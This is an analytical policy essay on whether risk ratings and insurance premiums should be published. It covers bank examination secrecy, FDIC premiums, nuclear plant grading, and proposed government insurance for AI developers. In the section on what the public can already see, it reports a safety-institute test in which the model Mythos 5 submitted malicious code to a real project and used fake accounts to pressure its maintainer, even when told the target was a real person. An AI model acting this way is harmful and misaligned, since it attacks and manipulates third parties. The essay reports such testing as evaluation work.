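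However, banks have never been able to count on complete secrecy. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Bulletin, explains that judges created the privilege and Congress never wrote it into a statute. When a lawsuit in federal court rests on state law, the court instead applies the state's privilege rules, which vary widely. Delaware strictly protects examination records. In a Kentucky case, a federal court found that the state gave them no protection, so FDIC and Federal Reserve records were open to the bank's opponent (the parties settled before the court could reconsider). If candor depends heavily on secrecy, bankers in Kentucky should be more guarded than bankers in Delaware, but the article does not test this.

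### When a judge asked for evidence

In 2016 Congress made it harder for agencies to rely on the exemption. An agency must now generally show that it "reasonably foresees" harm from releasing a record, as well as that the record falls within the exemption. A case about HSBC, a British bank that had admitted to failures in its controls against money laundering, became a rough test of the candor argument under this requirement. To avoid prosecution, HSBC agreed in 2012 to let an independent monitor inspect those controls, and in 2015 the monitor wrote a confidential report of more than 1,000 pages. The journalist Jason Leopold and the news company BuzzFeed sued for a redacted copy.

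The trial court ruled for the government, but the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice* (2024) because the government had not explained how releasing each part of the report would discourage cooperation. The government then submitted sworn statements from the Federal Reserve, a British regulator and HSBC, among others, and Judge Rudolph Contreras read the redacted report in private.

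Judge Contreras distinguished between banks and their employees in his January ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Jason Leopold, Buzzfeed Inc. v. Department of Justice* (2026). He doubted that banks would become "far less" cooperative, since HSBC had promised to cooperate or face prosecution. He cited a 1978 opinion in which Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the Comptroller of the Currency had a "considerable arsenal of weapons" for making banks cooperate, so the examinations might not need secrecy. But Contreras accepted that individual employees would become more guarded, out of loyalty to the bank or fear for themselves, even if the government removed their names.

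Contreras accepted this as a reason to withhold the monitor's criticisms where they drew on what employees had said, but not as a reason to withhold the "mundane" parts of the report. The government could still withhold the mundane parts because of a separate danger that foreign regulators would stop sharing information.

The distinction between banks and employees is sensible. Examiners can demand a bank's records, and lying to them is a crime. But they can't easily compel information they don't know to ask for, such as a loan officer's private doubts about a borrower. Still, the sworn statements were predictions from organizations that wanted secrecy, and Contreras accepted the prediction about employees because it seemed "logical" and "plausible".

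Leopold and BuzzFeed appealed. In July, before the appeals court had scheduled argument, the lobby groups Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the government in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ* (2026). They predict that if the government loses, banks and examiners would "sanitize their discussions" and avoid creating written records. They also quote the OCC's chief counsel, who told senators in 1964 that disclosure would "make bankers most reluctant to cooperate with our examiners". Their prediction is nearly the same as his was 62 years earlier, and they support it with much the same kind of evidence.

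These cases all concern documents that record what people said or thought. A one-digit rating or a premium does not reveal what any particular banker told an examiner. Karen Petrou, who runs a consulting firm, relies on this distinction in *Make Camels Ratings Public Already*. She would publish composite ratings and keep examination reports secret. When she proposed publishing ratings in 2001, regulators objected that they would find it harder to be frank with troubled banks.

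Publishing only the grade would still give banks more reason to hide bad news from examiners. For the bank in the earlier example, with an assessment base of $1 billion, a downgrade from 2 to 3 already adds about $152,000 a year to the premium. If the downgrade were public, and holders of $100 million in uninsured deposits demanded another 20 basis points, the bank would pay a further $200,000 a year, more than doubling the financial reward for hiding the problem. But a poor rating can also block a merger, which may matter far more to the bank than either sum, so managers have strong reasons to hide bad news even while ratings are confidential.

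### What changed when orders became public

The evidence about supervisors is better, and it comes from the 1989 law that made regulators publish their formal orders against troubled banks. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) reports that the FDIC had proposed publishing its own orders in 1985, but only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received were in favor and the plan stalled.

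To see how publication affected regulators, a researcher has to know what they did in secret. The Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* called any comparison with the years before the law impossible for this reason. But in *Observing Enforcement*, the published version of their study, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) reconstructed many of the secret orders from notices that the law required regulators to publish when they lifted an order. If regulators had issued the order before August 1989 and lifted it afterward, the notice revealed the bank's name and the original date. Kleymenova and Tomy added some secret orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives, and compared the secret orders with public ones from 1989 to 1997, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works.

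The table gives the direction of each main result in the 2022 article and, where possible, a figure from an earlier draft.

| After orders became public | 2022 article | Size in a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Orders issued | More | Regulators five times as likely to issue one (2019 draft) |
| Timing of orders | Sooner | 31% faster in places with higher news circulation (2020 draft) |
| Length of documents | Longer, with more boilerplate | 46% more words (2020 draft) |
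| Deposits at banks under orders | Uninsured deposits fell | Total deposits 3.2% to 7% lower (2019 draft) |
| Capital at banks under orders | Improved | Capital ratios up 1% relative to banks without orders (2020 draft) |
| Failure of banks under orders | Faster | 36% to 45% more likely, and 74% faster (2020 draft) |

The 2022 article's abstract confirms that failures came faster, but the percentages come from the drafts and may differ from the final ones. At least one estimate changed considerably between drafts. Kleymenova and Tomy compared a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) with one that had few (at the 25th). In the 2019 draft, the first bank was 1.27 times as likely as the second to receive an order before the law, and 1.81 times as likely afterward. In the 2020 draft, the figures were 1.48 and 1.75, so the increase was half as large. Both drafts and the published article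 found that regulators relied more on publicly visible warning signs after the law.

The method also misses some orders, as the 2019 draft acknowledges. If regulators issued an order in 1986 and lifted it in 1988, for example, they published no notice of it. The draft therefore goes back only four years before the law, on the grounds that banks and regulators take two to four years on average to resolve an order. If the length of orders were spread evenly over that range, about a quarter of the orders issued in those four years would still be missing. That could make an unchanged rate of orders look as if it had risen by a third, but not fivefold.

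The gap is more serious for the results on failure. A bank that received a secret order in 1987 and failed in 1988 would probably have left no later notice, so the surviving sample would understate how often banks under secret orders failed. The archive records should help if they include orders against banks that soon failed.

Kleymenova and Tomy also had to rule out other explanations, because Congress passed the law during the savings and loan crisis, when hundreds of savings institutions were failing and regulators had good reason to become tougher anyway. The results held up when they accounted for the crisis and for competition from savings institutions. Their most persuasive evidence, from the 2020 draft, is that regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue orders in counties with higher local newspaper circulation, relative to the period before the law. A national crisis would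 not obviously produce that pattern, though those counties surely differ in other ways too.

A 1991 law also complicates matters. It required supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital fell below fixed thresholds, and the 2019 draft's sample includes orders under that law. Regulators would probably have paid more attention to reported capital after 1991 even if every order had stayed secret. The law also required them to close a bank quickly once its capital was nearly gone, which could account for some of the faster failures.

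This result is mixed for the candor argument. Regulators acted more often and sooner when the public could see their orders, but the orders became more formulaic and, according to the 2020 draft, took another 5.5 years of education to understand. An enforcement order is a legal instrument, so examiners might not change their reports in the same way, especially if the reports stayed confidential and only the grade became public.

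### Whether acting sooner is a gain

If a bank is insolvent and still losing money, acting sooner is clearly a gain. The 2020 draft estimated that the timing of failure changed by almost nine months. If a doomed bank costs the insurance fund $2 million for every month it stays open, closing it nine months earlier saves $18 million. But if the bank would have recovered, closing it early destroys a viable business with no benefit.

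The study cannot fully separate these cases. Banks under public orders improved their capital and the quality of their assets, yet they failed faster, which seems to count against publication. According to Chicago Booth's account, they failed faster because depositors read about the orders and withdrew their money. However, a fall of 3 to 7 percent in total deposits would not normally ruin a sound bank, though a few banks may have lost much more than the average. Regulators may also have been closing hopeless banks that they would once have kept open. Without knowing how much each failure cost the insurance fund, it is hard to say which effect was larger.

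The shift toward public warning signs is more troubling. Suppose two banks publish identical accounts, but an examiner suspects that one has a dishonest lending chief. If ratings are confidential, the examiner can give that bank a 3 based on the suspicion. If they are published, the bank may demand proof, so it is safer to give both banks the 2 that their accounts suggest. Examiners are useful largely because they know things the accounts do not show. If publication makes them grade by the accounts, investors will learn less from the ratings and have less reason to want them.

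### Telling banks their own ratings

A smaller test came in the 1990s, when supervisors began telling banks more about their own ratings. Opponents had warned that this would weaken supervision. In a comment letter that Brookings published, Aaron Klein cites research by Feldman, Jagtiani and Schmidt as showing that it did not.

Accounts differ on what supervisors began telling banks in 1997. Klein writes that before then they did not tell a bank its rating at all. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 premium table, which let a bank roughly infer its composite rating from its own premium rate. Banks probably already knew their composite ratings, and supervisors began disclosing the component ratings as well in 1997, after the 1996 revision of the rating system.

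The research is mildly reassuring about whether examiners become more lenient when they have to face the managers they are grading. But the supervisors disclosed ratings only to the bank, so it can't show how examiners would grade if depositors and politicians could see the ratings too. Gopalan (2022), in *The effects of ratings disclosure by bank regulators*, found that private disclosure led affected banks to set money aside for loan losses in a more timely way, with the effect concentrated among banks below key rating thresholds. That is a good reason to tell a bank its rating, but it gives little support for publishing it.

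### Confidential grades for nuclear plants

The closest parallel outside banking is nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews their plants and grades them confidentially. When its reviewers find a large enough gap in a plant's performance, they write up the problem and its causes and work with the plant to fix it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also circulates reports on mishaps so other plants can avoid repeating them.

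Utilities have unusually good reasons to be frank with INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, every reactor operator has to contribute if an accident at any plant is costly enough. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government inspectors, describes the utilities as effectively one another's insurers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, similarly writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that utilities supported INPO because they recognized that the actions of any one of them affect all the rest. Many utilities also had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they risked losing few customers by admitting a weakness to a peer. Banks, however, compete for the same depositors, and AI developers compete at least as hard.

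Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, reportedly also adjusts its premiums by INPO grade. If so, the nuclear industry already has a risk-based premium built on a secret rating, much as the FDIC does. But this is poorly documented and should count as unconfirmed. Devanney makes a different claim, that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. In that case insurers would require membership, but the grade might not change the premium.

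INPO seems to have gained access through secrecy. It works in areas that the government regulator does not usually enter, and its members gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change", according to the NRC report. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing the grades with how plants later performed, so they have to take INPO's success largely on trust. INPO also seems to have less influence over new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups were balking at joining.

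The public can tolerate INPO's private grades partly because INPO is not the only inspector. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps a public record of how reactors perform, and it once published a watch list of troubled plants. A CAMELS rating, by contrast, is the government's own judgment, and depositors have no other official grade to consult.

### The case for publication on grounds of accountability

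Klein and Petrou worry less about what examiners write than about whether anyone acts on it. Klein argues that publishing composite ratings would force regulators to defend their assessments to the market and the public. Petrou cites Washington Mutual and Countrywide, two large mortgage lenders supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision. She argues that if the agency had been forced to disclose in 2007 what it should have known about them, ridicule would have pushed it to intervene, which might have averted billions in losses.

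Petrou's view comes partly from official reviews of failed banks, which describe warning signs that examiners missed or excused. These reviews are a delayed form of publication. When a failure causes the insurance fund a material loss, the law requires the supervisor's inspector general to investigate, and the Department of Justice's guide explains that the agency cannot use the bank exemption to censor the resulting report. Examiners therefore already know that outsiders may read about their decisions if the bank fails. They evidently still record problems, because Petrou found the examination reports behind the reviews even more damning than the reviews.

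Secrecy can also hide favoritism. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) says supervisors may warn a bank more than once before they downgrade it, and quotes a bank's chief executive who attributed delays to banks' "political contacts". It also cites a finding by Lambert that regulators are nearly 44 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobby, which is a reason to distrust regulators. But formal enforcement orders were already public in the years for which good lobbying records exist, so the finding is also a reason to doubt that publishing ratings would end favoritism.

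Opponents reply that public grades would make examiners more lenient, because no examiner wants to be the person who ruined a bank. Whether this is right probably depends on the bank. Suppose an examiner wants only to avoid blame. Let M be the blame for failing to downgrade a weak bank, W the blame for downgrading a sound one, and p the chance that the bank is weak. Downgrading is safer for the examiner when p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (M + W). Publication raises both M and W, but not necessarily equally.

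| | M | W | Examiner downgrades if the chance of weakness is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret grade | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Public grade, mostly insured deposits | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Public grade, mostly uninsured deposits | 6 | 12 | 67% |

A mistaken downgrade does limited harm at a bank with insured deposits, so the examiner worries more about missing a problem and becomes stricter. This fits what Kleymenova and Tomy found for the period after 1989, when most deposits at banks under public orders were probably insured. If the deposits are uninsured, a mistaken downgrade could start a run, so the examiner waits until the evidence is overwhelming. Publication could therefore make supervisors tougher on most banks but most hesitant about the ones that can fail fastest.

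## What a published premium would say about an AI developer

US bank supervisors have a long-established rating system and a published formula that turns ratings into premiums. Nothing comparable exists for AI developers, and as of December 2026 no government appears to offer them insurance against extreme losses at a price based on their risk. What a published rate would reveal about a developer depends on how a future insurer would calculate it, and existing proposals differ on the method.

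### Proposals for public cover

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a program much like deposit insurance. The government would promise to pay for disasters too large for any developer or private insurer to cover. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Trout measures size by effective compute, the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

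A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would regularly be surveyed on how likely each one is. Developers would be tempted to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20 percent of the panel to put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus.

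Trout does not discuss whether the public should see each developer's fee, but the survey method gives a reason for caution. The method works only if respondents predict each other's answers from their own knowledge of the subject, so Trout would bar them from polling experts shortly beforehand. If fees were published, every respondent could infer roughly what the previous panel thought. This might do little harm if the surveys were a year apart, because AI changes so much in a year.

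Other proposals rely more on private insurers. In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making insurance mandatory and leaving only strictly uninsurable risks to the government. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover each. They could buy it from a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or from a pool that the government forces insurers to join. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance.

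*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act's approach to nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Under an AI version, developers could pay premiums in return for government backing. The report also suggests that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models.

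The think tank CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop but introduce it in stages. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), it warns that a backstop approved before anyone has collected data on AI losses would be "authorized in the dark". Neither organization says in its outline of a backstop whether the public would see each developer's rate.

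China has gone further than the United States in using insurance to promote AI. According to CSIS, guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national risk reserve to support insurance in priority technologies, and a state-controlled insurer already covers some copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content. But these measures are meant to speed up the use of AI and do not charge frontier developers for the risk of a catastrophe.

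### Equal premiums for unequal risks

A premium is roughly the probability of a loss times the amount the insurer would pay, plus loadings for expenses, capital and uncertainty. Developers with very different risks can therefore owe the same amount. Suppose Developer A has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and Developer B has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $10 billion one. If the insurer covered the full loss, each would owe $50 million a year before loadings.

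| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a disaster | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Size of the loss | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Premium for full cover | $50 million | $50 million |
| Premium per dollar of full cover | 10 basis points | 50 basis points |
| Premium if cover stops at $10 billion | $10 million | $50 million |

Only B looks careless, since it is five times as likely to cause a disaster. A could be a very careful company with a powerful model and many customers. Someone who saw only the two $50 million premiums couldn't tell the companies apart.

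The last two rows suggest ways to avoid this problem. The insurer could publish the premium as a share of the cover, much as the FDIC expresses its rates in basis points. Or it could sell every developer the same amount of cover, low enough that any disaster would use it up. Either way, the published figures would reflect how likely each developer is to cause a disaster but not how bad the disaster would be, and for AI the severity may matter more.

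A change in a premium is also hard to interpret. In the first row of the next table, a developer has a 0.2 percent annual chance of causing a $40 billion loss, of which the insurer would pay $20 billion. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| | Annual chance | Loss | Limit on cover | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2% | $40 billion | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Twice as many customers | 0.4% | $40 billion | $20 billion | $80 million |
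| Weaker safeguards | 0.4% | $40 billion | $20 billion | $80 million |
| Higher limit | 0.2% | $40 billion | $40 billion | $80 million |
| More capable model that could do twice the damage | 0.2% | $80 billion | $20 billion | $40 million |

The premium doubles if the developer grows, if it neglects safety, or if the government simply decides that it needs more cover. Yet it stays the same when the model becomes capable of twice the damage, because the insurer's share of the loss has already reached the limit. (In practice, a more capable model would probably also make a disaster more likely, so the premium would rise somewhat.)

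### What people would read into the rate

A published premium may be worst at measuring an AI developer's safeguards. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurance, which suggests that AI premiums would depend heavily on things an insurer can easily check, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sector that uses its products. Unfortunately, most people would probably take a high premium as a judgment on the developer's safeguards, because they would blame the developer for weak ones.

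The US government set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so a well-run plant and a badly run one of the same size paid the same fee. If officials had published those fees, readers would have learned which plants were large.

An AI fee based only on effective compute would have the same flaw. It could also expose a trade secret, because anyone who knew the fee scale could work out the size of a developer's training run from its fee. If the insurer set the fee before training began, the fee could not reflect how the finished model behaves in tests.

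Insurers can do better than this. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium by what it calls an Engineering Rating Factor. AI developers' safeguards seem to differ enough to make inspection worthwhile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied greatly even though the models were similar in age and capability, and that report attributes most of the difference to safeguards.

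Loadings could also mislead the public. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. At 8 percent, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. If the insurer put the chance of a full payout at 2 percent, its expected loss would be $6 million, and it might charge the other $18 million mainly because it doesn't trust its own estimate. A reader who took 8 percent as the chance of a disaster would then have a figure four times the insurer's estimate.

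A public insurer could use smaller loadings, but other considerations would influence its rates. The FDIC knowingly understated the differences in risk when it set its first risk-based rates, and an AI insurer under pressure to protect a national industry might do the same. Two developers could then have similar rates but differ considerably in safety.

### Pricing without a record of losses

The FDIC can check its formula against many bank failures, but an AI insurer would have almost nothing comparable for catastrophes.

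Suppose six developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe, a total of 30 developer-years. If each developer's risk of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of this record would be 97 percent. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance would still be 74 percent. The record is consistent with either figure, but the annual premium for a $10 billion loss would be $10 million at the lower risk and $100 million at the higher. More years of data would help only if the risk stayed roughly constant, and new models keep changing it.

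Expert estimates of risk can differ widely, as they did in the early nuclear industry. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report from the same era put it at once in 20,000. For a $10 billion loss, those estimates imply annual premiums of $25 million and $500,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate, unlike the government's, was the right order of magnitude, which is some reason to trust premiums set by insurers more than premiums set by the government.

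A published AI premium would therefore be good evidence of the insurer's opinion but much weaker evidence of the actual risk. That opinion could still be useful if the insurer had information that others lacked, such as the results of classified tests. Otherwise, the insurer might know less than the companies whose risk it was pricing. Trout concedes that a government agency would struggle to price AI risk, because almost all the relevant expertise is inside the industry.

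Trout's survey is meant to avoid that problem, but the fee would then reflect probabilities estimated by a panel of outside experts and rival developers, not the government's own opinion. Newspapers would probably still report a high fee as the government's verdict.

Investors could also provide a public price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but absorb losses if a specified disaster occurs. The return investors demanded on a bond tied to one developer would give some idea of how risky they thought that developer was, without any official endorsing the figure. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that investors know far less than the developers, so someone would still have to assess the risk before the bond was issued.

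### Danger as proof of capability

Some customers might take a high premium as a sign that an AI developer's model is very capable, because models that could do great harm usually are. Depositors are unlikely to see anything good about a bank in a CAMELS rating of 5, the worst score.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. The company held back a public release and gave operators of critical infrastructure early access to fix their systems. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the head of the US National Security Agency told senators that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. That description is alarming, but it might also make the model attractive to security teams looking for weaknesses in their own software.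 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

Other models have been both high-risk and clearly useful. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber risk but has released it to the public. According to CSIS, the US government has used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

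This evidence supports only the claim that, in cybersecurity, some customers want the same abilities that make a model dangerous. It doesn't show that an official warning attracts buyers. Mozilla wanted a tool that finds bugs, and presumably would have wanted it even if no one had called it dangerous.

Those customers might not mind a premium that was high because the developer's models were very capable, but they should mind if the cause was poor safeguards. They could not tell which it was from a single figure. The restrictions on powerful models also seem to have had both causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that the government held back wider releases partly because it doubted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards were strong enough for such powerful systems.

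### What the public can already see

A published premium would add to a good deal of existing information about developers and their models. Companies publish some assessments of their own models, such as OpenAI's risk categories. The people who make these assessments know the model well, but their employer wants to sell it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes detailed findings about named models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it examined a test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

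In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, again with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. It said this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The October report is mostly about how a model behaved, while the December report is about what two models can do. A premium would combine both kinds of evidence in one figure and lose the distinction.

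The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies letter grades for their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The highest overall grade in its 2025 editions was a C+. The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", though the Commission may protect trade secrets. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading developers' largest models probably all exceed that, so the list can't show which of them is riskiest.

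| Public information | What it covers | Who decides | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk categories | Its own models | The developer | A broad category |
| UK AI Security Institute reports | Models in particular tests | A government body | Detailed findings |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' practices | A nonprofit | A letter grade |
| EU list | Models | The European Commission | Listed or not listed |
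| Published premium | A developer or a training run | A public insurer | An amount of money |

A published premium would add an official figure that compares every developer on one scale. The insurer would also have a reason to get the figure right, because it would have to pay for a disaster. That reason is weaker for a public insurer than for a private one, since taxpayers would bear much of the loss and the officials who set the rate might have left by then.

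Readers would learn more about what a model can do, or how it misbehaves, from the British reports than from the premium. The premium would be most useful to people who will not read those reports, but they are also the least likely to ask how much of the premium reflects size, capability or the limit on cover.

### The September accord and the secret review

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

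The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31. By January 31 they are to have minimum standards for their safety controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

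The auditors' findings will go to each company's board committee, which oversees the company's response. Neither Stan nor Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions any duty to publish the findings or give them to the government. Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, complains that the accord does not define who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. Another auditor also calls for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). Both would benefit from stricter requirements, but their concern is reasonable, because if one developer hires a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, the careful company could end up with the worse report.

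This matters because a future insurer would probably want to use the audits to set rates. It would need legal power to obtain them and common standards to make them comparable. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding rules could provide both the legal power and the standards.

The US government also learns about frontier models by reviewing them before release under a voluntary framework, which resulted from a June 2 executive order. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with a select group of companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

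If a public insurer could use the results of these reviews, publishing its rates would disclose part of what the government had kept secret, much as a small bank's premium can reveal its examination rating. If the formula and all the data except the review were public, outsiders could calculate the review's effect on the rate. If the insurer relied on judgment, they could only guess at the effect, but a sudden rise in one developer's rate just after a review would be a strong hint.

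## How customers, lenders and investors might react

A published bad rating is dangerous for a bank mainly because uninsured depositors might run. An AI developer has no depositors, but it depends on customers, lenders, data-center owners, shareholders, staff and insurers, and any of them might pull back if the government published a high premium for it. This would resemble a bank run only if they could leave quickly and had a reason to leave before the others did.

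### Who could leave an AI developer

| Group | How fast it could leave | Reason to hurry if others are leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Days to months | Weak, unless the developer might fail |
| Lenders | When a loan falls due or the developer needs a new one | Strong |
| Data-center owners | Usually years | Moderate, because they could be left with unpaid bills |
| Shareholders | Seconds, once the shares are listed | To sell before the price falls further |
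| Staff | Weeks | Moderate, especially if they hold shares |
| Private insurers | Usually at the yearly renewal | Moderate, if others' withdrawal suggests hidden risk |

Business customers can leave an AI developer almost as fast as depositors can leave a bank. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Drawing on its prospectus, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than the $16.8 billion it took in over the next three months.

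An AI developer's customers have little reason to rush to leave before others do. Bank depositors rush because the money may be gone if they wait, but a customer who waits still gets the service. Customers would need to hurry only if they expected the developer to fail or to stop improving its models.

The US Department of War's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how fast a large customer can switch AI developers. The department expelled Anthropic early in 2026 after a dispute over military use of its models. By mid-June, about three months later, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). As a party to the dispute, it had reason to make the move look easy. Businesses that already use several developers could probably switch faster. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran,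 2026) draws attention to the risk of relying on a single developer.

Other customers did not follow the department in large numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45 percent in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Combined with the half-year total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, and private buyers had little reason to think a quarrel about weapons and surveillance made its models dangerous to them. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in the third quarter largely to models that compared poorly with rivals'. If so, customers reacted more to product quality than to the government's hostility.

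Lenders are slower to leave than customers but have more reason to watch each other. They generally cannot recall a long-term loan over a borrower's insurance premium, but they can refuse the next one. Suppose a developer needs $30 billion to finish a data center, and each lender expects the others to provide only $20 billion. Each then has good reason to refuse, since an unfinished data center earns nothing. A published premium could set off such refusals even if it contained no new information for lenders, just as an outdated bank rating might set off a run.

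Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of computing from cloud companies, and Kahn puts its total commitments, including leased chips, at up to $750 billion. It owes much of this even if its customers use very little. But Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Anthropic could therefore manage without new lenders for a while, but a developer with similar commitments and less cash could not.

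Some of the debt behind Anthropic's computing belongs to other companies. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders with that guarantee depend mainly on Broadcom, so Anthropic's premium would matter less to them than to Broadcom and the lenders of the remaining $6 billion.

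Data-center owners and cloud companies are mostly bound by long contracts, such as a twenty-year lease in Kentucky that Cape Fear Advisors lists, though one contract apparently allows termination on ninety days' notice. Some suppliers are also investors. Amazon, for example, has put $8 billion into Anthropic and would damage that investment by cutting off the company's computing.

Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares to other investors in seconds, but this takes no cash out of the company. A lower share price harms the company later, when it needs to raise money or pay staff in shares. Shareholders might also struggle to make managers bring down a high premium. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

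Some staff already act on their own view of the risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning that the leading developers are "gambling with our lives". But staff like this researcher already know far more about their employer than they could learn from a premium. Staff can also act together quickly, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 when they threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, to Microsoft. But they were defending a leader and had another employer ready to take them. A high premium alone seems unlikely to provoke anything similar.

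Private insurers might react most directly, because they have so little data of their own that many would probably copy the government's rate. Banks' insurers cannot copy ratings this way, because regulators bar banks from disclosing their ratings to them. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic has also given some customers uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover certain losses without limit. If insurers withdrew, those promises would depend more on Anthropic's own money, and customers worried about lawsuits would have a new reason to leave.

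### What a panic would damage

The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret doesn't carry over directly to AI premiums. A bank's rating concerns its own solvency, and a panic over a bad rating can make the bank insolvent. An AI premium would mostly concern harm to other people. Losing half its customers would not make a developer's model any better at helping someone make a biological weapon, and the risk might even fall because there would be fewer chances for misuse.

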